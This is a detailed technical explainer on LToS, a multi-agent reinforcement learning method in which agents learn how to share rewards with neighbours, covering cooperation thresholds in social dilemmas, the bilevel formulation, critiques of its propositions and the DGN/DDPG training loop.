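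In Circular, the best weights give reward only to the two nearest agents, although every agent affects all the others. In a large ring, an agent that defects gains 2 in total and reduces each nearest neighbour's reward by 1.5. If it keeps 3/7 of its own reward, it retains 2 × 3/7 = 6/7 of a unit from defecting. If each nearest neighbour passes it 2/7 of their reward, it also loses 2 × 2/7 × 1.5 = 6/7 of a unit, which is just enough to deter it. An agent two steps away loses only half as much, so receiving the same share of that agent's reward would deter half as well. As the ring grows, the largest share an agent can keep approaches $c/(c+4d)$.

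Tycoon is harder because one agent has to share its reward with all the others. With ten agents who all cooperate, the tycoon earns 27 and each of the others earns 3. An outer agent that keeps 1/4 of its own reward needs 1/12 of the tycoon's to make cooperation worthwhile. The tycoon must therefore give the nine outer agents 3/4 of its reward in total, and keeps 1/4. The 2025 summary suggests that the best-connected agent may set the limit in other networks as well.

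The outer agents, by contrast, have reward left over. Each keeps 1/4 of its reward and needs to pass only 1/12 to the tycoon, which leaves 2/3. It can't keep this surplus, because keeping more than 1/4 would make defection the better choice. If all the surplus goes to the tycoon, the final rewards are 27 for the tycoon and 3 for each of the others, the same as without sharing. If the outer agents give it to one another, the tycoon ends with 9 and each of them with 5. Both arrangements make cooperation dominant and have the same $g^*$. The second is impossible where only neighbours can share, as in LToS, because an outer agent's only neighbour is the tycoon.

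### Cooperation below the threshold

Rational agents are guaranteed to cooperate when cooperation is the dominant strategy, but agents may also cooperate when it isn't. In *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors*, Wu and Yang (2014) simulated 65,536 players on a square lattice. Each player played the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours and shared a fixed fraction of its payoff equally among them. After each round, players could copy a randomly chosen neighbour who had done better, and were more likely to do so when the difference was larger.

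With four neighbours, under the formula $c/(c+kd)$, players who keep 80% of their reward should cooperate only if the benefit is at least 16 times the cost. In the simulation, some cooperators survived until this benefit-to-cost ratio fell to about 6. For players who kept 60%, the formula gives a minimum ratio of 6, and cooperators survived down to about 3. Even without any sharing, cooperators survived at ratios above roughly 11.

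Wu and Yang attribute this to clustering. Cooperators in a compact group mostly meet one another, so they earn more than the defectors around them, and their neighbours copy them. Sharing strengthens the effect because a cooperator's neighbours then have more to share. The result doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its own rewards instead of copying whoever did best. It does suggest treating the thresholds as sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

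### Where the theory stops

Some games aren't dilemmas in this sense because the best outcome requires someone to defect. Willis and colleagues construct one called Too Many Cooks in Prison. It is the three-player Symmetrical game, except that everyone loses 1 if all three take the same action. The total reward is 6 if all cooperate and 7 if exactly one player defects.

Reward exchange treats the players identically, so it can't determine which of them should defect. At $s = 3/5$, all three of the best outcomes are Nash equilibria and none is dominant. Unequal weights can make one of these outcomes dominant if the players agree beforehand who will defect, but each player may then keep only 3/11 of its reward. The chosen defector gives away the other 8/11 and receives nothing from the cooperators. The defector ends with about 1.1, while the cooperators get almost 3 each.

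An agent might also refuse to commit to sharing. In the game of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate expects to get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the sharing agreement, so it has no reason to sign. Economists have found a similar limit for payments that depend on what the other players do. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) reports that letting players make binding offers before a game doesn't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing. Learning agents can also make contracts or trade shares in one another's rewards. These problems don't arise if a single designer trains the whole network and can impose the weights.

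Making cooperation dominant does not determine who ends up with the reward. Suppose player 1's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are tripled, so that mutual cooperation earns 9 and 3. (Willis and colleagues also slightly reduce player 1's reward for defecting alone, to keep the game a dilemma.) With the best weights, both players keep half their reward and give half away, so each ends up with 6. Player 1 would need to give only 1/18 of its reward to keep player 2 cooperating, but player 1 would itself defect unless it gave away another 4/9.

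Willis and colleagues suggest giving such a surplus to a third party, called the lawyer, who later divides it among those who cooperated. A player can then get back some of its own surplus without gaining a reason to defect. In this game the lawyer would hold 4, and if the players agreed to aim for a two-to-one ratio, their final rewards would be 8 and 4. The final split doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about the global objective, because the shaped rewards are just a training signal.

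When players choose an amount instead of one of two actions, there may be no threshold. Apt and Schäfer find a finite selfishness level for a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute, but an infinite one for the tragedy of the commons, in which they choose how much of a common resource to use. Near the best outcome in the commons, using slightly more barely reduces the group's total payoff, while the player's own gain is proportional to the extra amount, so no partial sharing completely removes the temptation to use more.

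Even when the value is infinite, sharing part of the reward can recover much of the loss. Suppose two agents harvest amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and agent $i$ earns $x_i(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Selfish agents each take 1/3 and earn 0.222 in total, while the best possible total is 0.25. If each keeps 3/4 of its reward and gives the rest to the other, they take 0.3 each and earn 0.24 in total, which recovers nearly two thirds of the loss. Willis and colleagues later analysed a game in which agents choose how much to contribute, and found one threshold for partial cooperation and a lower one for full cooperation. They also extended the self-interest level to Markov games, where they estimate it by training agents that keep different shares of their reward.

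## Two policies per agent: one sets the shares, one acts

Calculating the thresholds in the previous section requires knowing every payoff in advance. LToS agents don't have this information, so they learn their sharing weights from experience while learning how to act. Each agent has a high-level policy $\phi_i$ that divides up its reward and a low-level policy $\pi_i$ that chooses its actions.

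Write $w_i^{\text{out}}$ for agent $i$'s outgoing weights (all $w_{ij}$) and $w_i^{\text{in}}$ for its incoming weights (all $w_{ji}$). The retained share $w_{ii}$ belongs to both.

| | High-level policy $\phi_i$ | Low-level policy $\pi_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | observation $o_i$ | observation $o_i$ and incoming weights $w_i^{\text{in}}$ |
| **Output** | outgoing weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$ | an action in the environment |
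| **Aim** | the global objective | agent $i$'s own shaped return |

### What happens in a time step

At the start of each step, neighbours exchange observations. Each agent's high-level policy then chooses its outgoing weights, and the agent sends them to its neighbours. Once every agent knows its incoming weights, the low-level policies choose actions. The environment returns rewards, neighbours exchange them, and each agent computes its shaped reward.

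The low-level policy needs the incoming weights as input because the best action can depend on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, players do best by defecting if both keep 90% of their rewards, but by cooperating if both keep half. A policy that didn't receive the weights would act the same way in both cases until further training changed it.

The high-level policy can also run less often than the low-level one. In Yi and colleagues' traffic experiments, it chose new sharing weights only every 15 steps, or two and a half minutes, while the low-level policy could change the lights every 10 seconds.

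### Choosing shares by the behaviour they produce

Because the low-level policies adapt to the shares, good shares are those that lead to good behaviour. Yi and colleagues write this as a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\phi}\; J\big(\boldsymbol\phi, \boldsymbol\pi^*(\boldsymbol\phi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \boldsymbol\pi^*(\boldsymbol\phi) = \text{the outcome of learning under } \boldsymbol\phi$$

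Here $\boldsymbol\phi$ is the joint high-level policy, $J$ is the global objective, and $\boldsymbol\pi^*(\boldsymbol\phi)$ is the Nash equilibrium or other stable outcome that the low-level policies reach when each maximises its own shaped return.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) uses the same structure for a single agent. The agent learns from a modified reward, and an upper level adjusts that modification based on how much true reward the resulting policy earns. In LToS, many low-level policies respond to the shares and to one another, so the same shares may lead to more than one outcome.

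The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why setting the shares is difficult. If both players keep the same share $s$, they earn 6 in total when $s$ is below 3/4 and 2 when it is above. At exactly 3/4, every outcome is an equilibrium, so the total could be 2, 4 or 6. Away from 3/4, a small change in $s$ leaves the total unchanged, so the players can't tell from it which direction is better.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) addresses this problem in a setting where the lower level must also respect constraints. It avoids assuming a unique solution by defining the upper-level objective as the expected result of whatever policy a fixed learning algorithm returns. This also seems the more realistic way to think about LToS, whose low-level policies are still learning when the high-level policies adjust the shares. Gradual learning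 helps here, because the sudden jump at 3/4 becomes a slope when players shift only gradually towards cooperation.

### Why shaped values add up to the global value

The high-level policies need an estimate of how good a set of shares is for the whole network. Proposition 4.1 of Yi and colleagues shows how to build one from values the agents already learn.

Let $v_i(s; \mathbf{w})$ be agent $i$'s expected shaped return from state $s$ when the current weights are $\mathbf{w}$ and the high-level policies choose all later weights. Add these values over all agents:

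$$Q(s, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i(s; \mathbf{w})$$

The proposition is that, for given low-level policies, $Q$ is the action value of the joint high-level policy. That policy's action is the whole set of weights, and its return is the global objective.

The proof treats the low-level policies as part of the environment. Choosing $\mathbf{w}$ in state $s$ then leads to state $s'$ with probability

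$$p_w(s' \mid s, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s, \mathbf{w})\, p(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$$

so the joint high-level policy faces an ordinary problem for one learner. Adding up the agents' value equations gives

$$Q(s, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \sum_i r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_w(s' \mid s, \mathbf{w})\, V(s')$$

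where $V(s')$ is the average of $Q(s', \mathbf{w}')$ over the weights the high-level policies might choose next. The equation contains environment rewards instead of shaped ones because sharing conserves the total. The weights appear on the right only through the behaviour of the low-level policies.

The Prisoner's Dilemma again serves as an example, with players who respond optimally to the shares. If neither shares, both defect and each has a value of 1. If only A shares, giving B half of its reward, B cooperates but A still defects. A then receives 4 from the environment and B receives 0, so each has 2 after sharing. If both give half, both cooperate and each has 3. The summed values of 2, 4 and 6 rank the three arrangements correctly.

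The result holds only while the low-level policies stay fixed. When they learn, the value of a set of shares changes, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that alternating training between the two levels will converge. It also doesn't show how strongly the low-level policies respond to the shares. If they ignored the shares, every set of shares would have the same value and the high-level policies would have nothing to learn.

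The sum is exact when each $v_i$ depends on the full state and all the weights, but in practice it is approximate, because an LToS agent estimates its value from its own observation and incoming weights. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-Agent Markov Entanglement*, study a similar approximation, which replaces the value of a global state with a sum of functions of the agents' local states. They note that researchers have long used such sums with little theory to explain why they work. They relate the error to how "entangled" the agents are, and prove that for one widely used class of policies the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. Their guarantee doesn't cover LToS, whose policies are designed to make each agent's behaviour depend on its neighbours.

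### Splitting the high-level policy among the agents

Proposition 4.1 concerns a joint policy that chooses every weight in the network together, which would require a central controller. By Proposition 4.2, the agents can learn this policy in a decentralised way, as a product of separate policies:

$$\boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{w} \mid s) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(w_i^{\text{out}} \mid s)$$

The proof uses a Markov random field, a set of random variables on a graph in which each variable is independent of the rest of the graph once the values of the variables joined to it are known. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem then allows the joint probability to be written as a product of factors, one for each group of variables that are all joined to one another.

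In this proof, the quantities are the sharing weights. For the line of three agents in the second section, they are the seven letters in this matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{11} & w_{12} & 0 \\ w_{21} & w_{22} & w_{23} \\ 0 & w_{32} & w_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

Weights in the same row come from one giver and must sum to one, so the proof joins them. It also joins all the weights in the same column, which go to one receiver. Yi and colleagues keep only the factors for rows, stating that only the weights from one giver form a maximal group. Since each agent controls one row, the policy then splits into one part per agent. But the weights in a column are also all joined to one another, so the full product should have factors for columns as well.

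The column factors matter because givers may need to coordinate. Suppose agent 2 can do something that costs it 1 and gains agents 1 and 3 each 2. If it keeps half of its own reward, it will do so when

$$2w_{12} + 2w_{32} > 0.5$$

The shares of reward that agents 1 and 3 give agent 2 must add up to more than 25%. If agent 3 gives 20%, agent 1 needs to give only slightly more than 5%, but if agent 3 gives nothing, agent 1 must give more than 25%. Agent 1 has to choose its share before it learns what agent 3 has chosen.

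The theorem also requires every combination of values to have positive probability. Individual weights that must sum to one don't meet this condition, because an agent can't give 90% of its reward to each of two others. Treating each row of weights as a single quantity would avoid the problem.

There is a simpler argument for the product form. With the low-level policies fixed, choosing the weights jointly is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the states and possible weights are finite in number, some optimal policy assigns one set of weights to each state. If every agent saw the full state, each could follow that policy by looking up its own row, so the split policy could still be optimal. Agents with partial observations may not have enough information to do this. Agents that learn separately may also fail to find the best combination, like the pair in the second section that got stuck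 on the worse of two equilibria despite having identical rewards.

The term "mean-field approximation" usually means more than a product of separate policies. It means the product that comes closest to a given joint distribution. Qu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it in this sense for actions. Starting from the same locality assumption as Yi and colleagues, they prove that the best joint policy is a Markov random field when the objective also rewards randomness in the choice of actions. They then look for the separate policies $q_i$ that minimise a standard measure of the difference from the joint policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the field involves at most two agents' actions at a time, the solution satisfies

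$$\log q_i(a_i \mid s) = c_i + \psi_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i,\, j \neq i} \mathbb{E}_{a_j \sim q_j}\big[\psi_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)\big]$$

The function $\psi_i$ scores agent $i$'s action on its own, $\psi_{ij}$ scores how well that action fits a neighbour's, and $c_i$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each agent's policy thus depends explicitly on its neighbours' policies, and neighbours exchange messages to align them. The proof of Proposition 4.2 doesn't minimise any such difference, so it doesn't measure how much the agents lose by choosing their shares separately.

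### Effects beyond the neighbourhood

Even with separate policies, each agent still needs a way to pursue a global objective that it can't observe. The proof of Proposition 4.2 argues that agent $i$ can maximise the summed value of its own neighbourhood instead:

$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} v_j(s; w_j^{\text{in}})$$

Its reason is that agent $i$'s weights are uncorrelated with the values of agents outside the neighbourhood. This is true if no agent changes its behaviour, but then agent $i$'s weights only redistribute its reward within the neighbourhood, and the sum doesn't change either. Shares can raise the sum only by changing behaviour, and a neighbour's changed behaviour also affects that neighbour's other neighbours.

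In the earlier example on the line, agent 1 gives half of its reward to agent 2, and agent 3 gives agent 2 a fifth. Suppose agent 2 can take an action that raises agent 1's environment reward by 4 and lowers agent 3's by 6. The changes are:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment reward** | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| **Shaped reward** | +2 | +0.8 | −4.8 | −2 |

Agent 2 gains 0.8, so it takes the action. Agent 1's neighbourhood consists of agents 1 and 2, and together they gain 2.8 while the network loses 2. If agent 1 gave away less than 30% of its reward, agent 2 would lose from the action and would not take it. The neighbourhood sum therefore leads agent 1 towards the larger share, which is worse for the network.

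Agent 3 can respond by giving agent 2 more than a third of its own reward, which ensures that agent 2 holds back and so benefits agent 3's neighbourhood. Agent 1 can then raise its share again. The two high-level policies work against each other until agent 3 gives away more than two thirds of its reward, at which point the action also harms agent 1's neighbourhood.

To count the effects of its shares within one time step, an agent would need the environment rewards of all agents up to two edges away. The effects spread further through later states. The neighbourhood sum should work reasonably well where these effects fade quickly with distance, but it isn't equivalent to the global objective, as Yi and colleagues describe it.

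### A mismatch between outgoing and incoming weights

To use one network for both policies' values, Yi and colleagues also equate two quantities for each agent:

$$q_i(s, w_i^{\text{out}}) = v_i(s; w_i^{\text{in}})$$

The left side is the high-level policy's value for agent $i$'s outgoing weights, and the right side is the low-level policy's value for the agent's situation, given its incoming weights. The paper derives this equality from Proposition 4.1, but that proposition equates sums over all agents, which doesn't imply that the terms are equal for each agent.

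With only two agents, an agent's incoming weights at least determine the rest. Agent 1 knows $w_{11}$ and $w_{21}$, and each giver's weights sum to one, so it can work out $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$. This no longer works on the line of three. Suppose agent 2 switches from giving each neighbour 25% of its reward to giving agent 1 40% and agent 3 10%. Its incoming weights stay the same, so the right side of the equation doesn't change. But agents 1 and 3 now have different incentives, and the value of agent 2's choice should reflect how they respond.

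Under the equation, each high-level policy would also maximise its own agent's shaped return, which contradicts the stated aim. Yi and colleagues' training algorithm doesn't follow the equation literally. Each neighbour reports how its estimated value changes with the share it receives, and the giver combines these reports to adjust its outgoing weights. An agent therefore tries to raise the sum of the value estimates in its neighbourhood, as in the proof of Proposition 4.2.

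### Ignoring how shares change what others learn

Adjusting the shares by gradient requires knowing how the low-level policies will respond, and training them to convergence after every small change would take too long. Yi and colleagues start from a common shortcut, which replaces the full response by a single learning step. If $J_j^w$ is agent $j$'s shaped return and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the updated policy is

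$$\pi_j' = \pi_j + \alpha \nabla_{\pi_j} J_j^w$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for agent $i$'s high-level policy then has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\phi_i} J(\boldsymbol\phi, \boldsymbol\pi') + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla^2_{\phi_i, \pi_j} J_j^w \; \nabla_{\pi_j'} J(\boldsymbol\phi, \boldsymbol\pi')$$

LToS keeps the part before the plus sign and drops the sum, which captures how sharing acts as an incentive by changing what other agents learn to do. In each dropped term, the second derivative measures how a change in agent $i$'s shares would alter what agent $j$ learns, and the last factor measures how that change in agent $j$'s policy would affect the global objective.

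The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this can matter. Suppose each player cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the shares. Each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total, so the expected total is $2 + 2p_1 + 2p_2$. This doesn't contain the retained share $s$, so the part of the gradient that LToS keeps is zero. But cooperating changes a player's shaped reward by $3 - 4s$, so one learning step gives

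$$p' = p + \alpha(3 - 4s)$$

and the dropped part is $2 \times 2 \times (-4\alpha) = -16\alpha$. It correctly indicates that the players should keep less.

LToS can still learn in such a case because its low-level policies take the incoming weights as an input. If a player has learned to cooperate more often when it receives a larger share of the other's reward, raising that share immediately changes its behaviour, and the part of the gradient that LToS keeps includes this effect. In a game played once, the dropped term would add nothing if the low-level policies had learned the best response to every possible set of weights. To come close to that, they must have been trained on a wide range of shares. They also take only the current shares as input, so they can't react to a change in how the high-level policies will share later until they have learned from it.

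Yi and colleagues say they dropped the term to reduce computation. They add that doing so caused no significant loss of performance in two other fields, and cite one work from each. In one of these, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) trained a network's starting parameters so that it could learn new tasks in a few steps. On an image-recognition test with one example per class, accuracy was 48.07% without the second derivatives and 48.70% with them. With five examples per class, it was 63.15% without them and 63.11% with them. Leaving them out made the network computations about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives may be close to zero because the type of network they used behaves almost linearly over small regions.

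The other citation gives weaker support. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) uses a two-level scheme to design neural networks and describes the version without second derivatives as "empirically worse". The simpler version's best design misclassified 3.00% of test images, against 2.76% for the full version. On a language task, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 57.6 instead of 55.7. However, its search for the image network took 1.5 days on one graphics processor, against four days for the full version.

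Keeping the term might not have improved LToS, because a single learning step only crudely approximates the full response. *Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters* (2019) reports that adding the one-step term to DARTS lowered validation accuracy in a typical search, and proposes a more accurate estimate. The approximation may be even cruder in LToS, whose low-level policies need more than one step to converge, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge.

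Whether omitting second derivatives does harm depends on how the upper level affects the result. In *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019), one network adapts to new video while another sets the weight of each part of the error during adaptation. The weighting network affects the result only through the learning step, so the version without second derivatives can't train it.

The same would be true of LIO, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. A LIO agent gives others rewards on top of their environment rewards, but the recipients' policies don't take these extra rewards as an input. Without the term, LIO's gradient would contain only the penalty for giving, and agents would learn to give nothing. LIO therefore calculates how an extra reward changes each recipient's next update, which requires the giver to know or model how the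 others learn.

Saxena and Aggarwal account for the effect of the learning steps without differentiating through them. They randomise the rewards used in lower-level training while keeping the averages the same, so that the upper level affects training only through known probabilities. Similarly, an agent could pass on its whole reward 30% of the time instead of 30% of its reward every time. Their method gives a gradient that is correct on average, but halving the permitted error at the lower level multiplies the number of samples in their bound by about 64. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) instead estimates the full gradient from samples of the lower-level agents' behaviour, and works without knowledge of their learning algorithm. However, it has a single leader at the upper level, so a network like that of LToS would still need a way to divide the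 leader's role among the agents.

### Agents with a common designer

LToS assumes that every high-level policy serves the global objective. Only the low-level policies are self-interested, and the high-level ones adjust their rewards so that this self-interest harms the global objective less. This assumption makes sense if one designer builds all the agents. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (2024) lists LToS among cooperative methods for agents with individual rewards, separately from methods where each agent seeks only its own return.

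Rival owners would have reason to train their high-level policies to serve their own agents rather than the global objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each give away half of their reward cooperate and get 3 each. If A gives away just over a sixth while B still gives away half, both still do best to cooperate, but A now gets almost 4 and B just over 2. The total is still 6, so both arrangements are equally good under the global objective, whereas a high-level policy trained to serve A would choose the smaller share.

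A designer who controls every agent could instead train the actions directly on the global objective, so LToS is worth the added complexity only if shares are easier than actions to learn from a network-wide signal. They may be, because an agent with four neighbours has only four free numbers to set, it can leave them unchanged for many steps, and its low-level policy learns from a reward that contains only its own neighbourhood's terms. But credit assignment is still a problem, because the high-level policy has to work out which shares led to better behaviour, and under the approximations above it does this using only its neighbourhood's values.

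## The training loop and the messages it needs

To improve its shares, an LToS agent has to learn how they affect its neighbours' values, which only the neighbours can estimate. In Yi and colleagues' training procedure (Algorithm 1), neighbours exchange observations, sharing weights, rewards and gradients. The procedure combines two older methods, using DGN to train the low-level policy, which acts, and DDPG to train the high-level policy, which sets the shares.

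### The two methods underneath

DGN (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018, *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*) is Q-learning for agents on a graph. It encodes each agent's observation as a list of numbers. An attention layer scores how relevant each neighbour's list is to the agent, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the lists. The Q-network then estimates a Q-value for each action. Listing the neighbours in a different order doesn't change the sum.

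In the original DGN, all agents share one set of network parameters and pool their gradients. Algorithm 1 gives each agent its own parameters and adds the agent's incoming sharing weights to the Q-network's inputs.

Q-learning is a poor fit for choosing shares, because it compares the Q-values of all possible actions and shares vary continuously. Even if shares had to be multiples of 10%, an agent with four neighbours could divide its reward in 1,001 ways. DDPG, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, avoids the comparison. Its actor network outputs an action directly, and its critic network estimates that action's Q-value. The slope of the critic's estimate shows which small change to the action would raise the Q-value, and the actor's parameters $\theta$ move in that direction:

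$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\phi(s)}\; \nabla_{\theta}\, \phi(s)\right]$$

Both methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, called minibatches. Both calculate their training targets with target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the trained networks. In the LToS traffic runs, each update moved the copy's weights a tenth of the way towards those of the trained network. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many environments without target networks.

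### One Q-network for both policies

LToS doesn't need to train a separate DDPG critic for each agent's outgoing weights, because the low-level Q-networks already provide the value estimates. Agent $j$'s network takes the share $w_{ij}$ as an input, and its highest Q-value estimates the shaped return agent $j$ will earn with the shares it receives. By Proposition 4.1, these values add up to the value of the shares for the whole network of agents. The slope of agent $j$'s highest Q-value with respect to $w_{ij}$ is therefore agent $j$'s part of the slope that DDPG needs.

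Agent $i$'s critic consists of its own Q-network and those of its neighbours, so agents have to send each other gradients. The critic also has DDPG's weaknesses, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists as overestimated values and sensitivity to settings. An overestimate that is the same for all shares does no harm, since only the slope of the values with respect to the shares matters. But a Q-network can get this slope badly wrong even when its value estimates are quite accurate.

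### Acting and storing

Lines 4 to 10 of Algorithm 1 cover the time step described in the previous section, in which neighbours exchange their observations (line 4), their sharing weights (line 6) and their rewards (line 9). To explore during training, each agent also adds random noise to its outgoing weights (line 5) and sometimes takes a random action instead of the one with the highest Q-value (line 7). At the end of the step, it stores its observation, incoming weights, action, shaped reward, next observation and list of neighbours (line 10).

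The next observation includes what the neighbours observe, so an agent can complete the record only after the exchange at the start of the next step.

The noise in line 5 matters because a Q-network can learn the effect of a share only from records in which that share varied. Yi and colleagues tested LToS on a corridor version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a foraging game, a six-by-six traffic grid and part of Shenzhen's road network. The scale of the noise was a quarter of the exploration rate in the traffic tests but a fortieth in the foraging game, so the foraging agents tried shares closer to those their policies chose.

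### Learning from stored records

Lines 14 to 22 update both policies:

1. Each agent draws a minibatch of records (line 14).
2. The target copies of the high-level policies choose weights for the next observation in each record, and neighbours exchange them (line 15).
3. Each agent computes a target for its Q-value, $y_i = r_i^w + \gamma\, q_i'(o_i', a_i'; w_i^{\text{in}\prime})$, where $q_i'$ is the target network and $a_i'$ is the target policy's action (line 16).
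4. Each agent updates its Q-network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target (line 17).
5. The current high-level policies choose weights for the original observation in each record, and neighbours exchange these too (line 18).
6. Each agent calculates the slope of its highest Q-value with respect to each incoming weight, and returns it to the neighbour that set the weight (lines 19 and 20).
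7. Each agent uses the returned slopes to update its high-level policy, and then updates its target networks (lines 21 and 22).

If $q_j^{\max}$ is agent $j$'s highest Q-value, agent $i$ moves its high-level parameters $\theta_i$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\partial q_j^{\max}}{\partial w_{ij}}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} w_{ij}$$

where $D$ is the minibatch. Line 17 can use the stored weights, because they are an input to the Q-network and the stored reward matches them. Line 18 needs new ones, because the slope has to be measured at the shares the current policy would choose.

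Algorithm 1 uses the same minibatch for both levels. In the two games, however, the batch size is set to 10 records for the low-level policy and 32 for the high-level one, so those runs must have departed from the printed algorithm.

### What the exchanged gradients can carry

If agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a slightly larger share and nobody's behaviour changes, agent $j$'s value rises by the extra share times $r_i$. The same is true of any recipient, including agent $i$ itself, so every returned slope contains the term $r_i$. Moving a share from one recipient to another therefore leaves the total value unchanged if behaviour stays the same.

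The high-level policy ends in a softmax, which makes its outputs positive and makes them sum to one. A term common to all the slopes therefore does not affect the policy's update, and the agent can learn only from the remainder, which comes from changed behaviour. This remainder may be small compared with the errors. If 20 cars are queuing at a junction, each slope contains −20, and a 5% disagreement between two Q-networks about that queue adds an error of 1.

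How much of the remainder reaches the giver depends on each Q-network's inputs. Yi and colleagues don't analyse this, so what follows is a deduction from Algorithm 1.

In an example with two agents, agent 1 can help agent 2, which raises agent 2's reward by 3 and lowers agent 1's by about 1, though the exact loss varies from case to case. Each agent keeps 3/4 of its reward and gives 1/4 to the other. Agent 1 is indifferent when the loss is exactly 1, because after sharing it gains 3 × 1/4 and loses 1 × 3/4. If agent 2 raises its share to agent 1 by a small amount $\delta$, the probability that agent 1 helps rises by some amount $k\delta$. In these extra cases the loss is close to 1, so the expected total reward rises by about $(3 - 1)k\delta = 2k\delta$.

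Agent 1 was nearly indifferent in those cases, so its new behaviour hardly changes its own value. Agent 2 gets the whole gain, since 3 × 3/4 − 1 × 1/4 = 2. Agent 2's Q-network takes the retained share $w_{22}$ as an input, but not the outgoing weight $w_{21}$. With two agents, $w_{21} = 1 - w_{22}$, so the network can learn the gain as an effect of $w_{22}$, and its slope includes the full $2k$.

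Agent 2 now has another neighbour, agent 3, which can't help anyone. Agent 2 keeps half of its reward and gives a quarter to each neighbour. More help from agent 1 still adds $2k$ to the total per unit of share. Of this, $1.25k$ goes to agent 2's value (3 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/4) and $0.75k$ to agent 3's (3 × 1/4).

This time, a fall in $w_{22}$ doesn't show which neighbour received more. If such increases were split equally between the neighbours in the stored records, agent 2's network learns only the average effect, $0.625k$. Agent 3's network takes $w_{23}$ as an input but not $w_{21}$. When $w_{23}$ rises, on average half of the increase comes from agent 1's share, so the network learns that a larger $w_{23}$ goes with less help for agent 2, a loss of $0.375k$. Agent 1's slope adds nothing beyond the common term.

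| Agent 2 moves a share | True gain in total reward | Gain according to the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| from itself to agent 1 | $2k$ | $0.625k$ |
| from agent 3 to agent 1 | $2k$ | $0.375k$ |
| from itself to agent 3 | $0$ | $0.25k$ |

The slopes correctly favour agent 1, but at less than a third of the true strength. They also favour giving to agent 3 over keeping the reward, although giving to agent 3 achieves nothing. If agent 2 had four neighbours and only one responded, its own network would estimate the gain from a fall in $w_{22}$ at only a quarter of its true size. LToS agents should therefore learn how much to keep more easily than whom to give the rest to. This is a disadvantage in games like Cyclical, where sharing with the right agent lets everyone keep far more.

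Giving each agent's Q-network that agent's outgoing weights as inputs would recover part of the signal without extra messages. In the example, agent 2's network could then learn the $1.25k$ as an effect of $w_{21}$. Agent 2 would have to send agent 3 all of its weights, instead of one, for agent 3's network to learn its part correctly.

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 conference version of their paper, Yi, Li and colleagues varied the number of neighbours in the foraging game from one to five. The agents did best with three. The researchers' explanation is that dividing a reward among more neighbours is harder to learn. The missing inputs would make it harder still, but the test can't separate this effect from the difficulty of setting more shares.

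### Counting the messages

For an agent with four neighbours and a minibatch of 20 records, Algorithm 1 requires the following:

| What the agent sends | Line | Amount | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 4 | 4 per step | Yes |
| Sharing weights | 6 | 4 per step | Yes |
| Environment rewards | 9 | 4 per step | No |
| Weights for the next observations | 15 | 80 per update | No |
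| Weights for the original observations | 18 | 80 per update | No |
| Gradients | 20 | 80 per update | No |

The agent therefore sends 12 messages per step, plus 160 weights and 80 gradients per update, and receives as many. It doesn't need to send the gradient for the share of reward it keeps. The high-level policy doesn't change until line 21, so an agent could send the weights from lines 15 and 18 together. Each neighbour would then get one message with 40 weights and another with 20 gradients per update.

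Updates are infrequent, which limits the messages they add. On the six-by-six grid, the high-level policy learned once every 20 episodes from a sample of 1,000 records. If the agents went through that sample once, in batches of 20, an agent with four neighbours would have sent 8,000 weights and 4,000 gradients per update. Each episode simulates an hour in 360 steps, so the agent also sent 28,800 observations and 28,800 rewards over the same 20 episodes. The update would therefore have increased the number of messages it sent by about a fifth.

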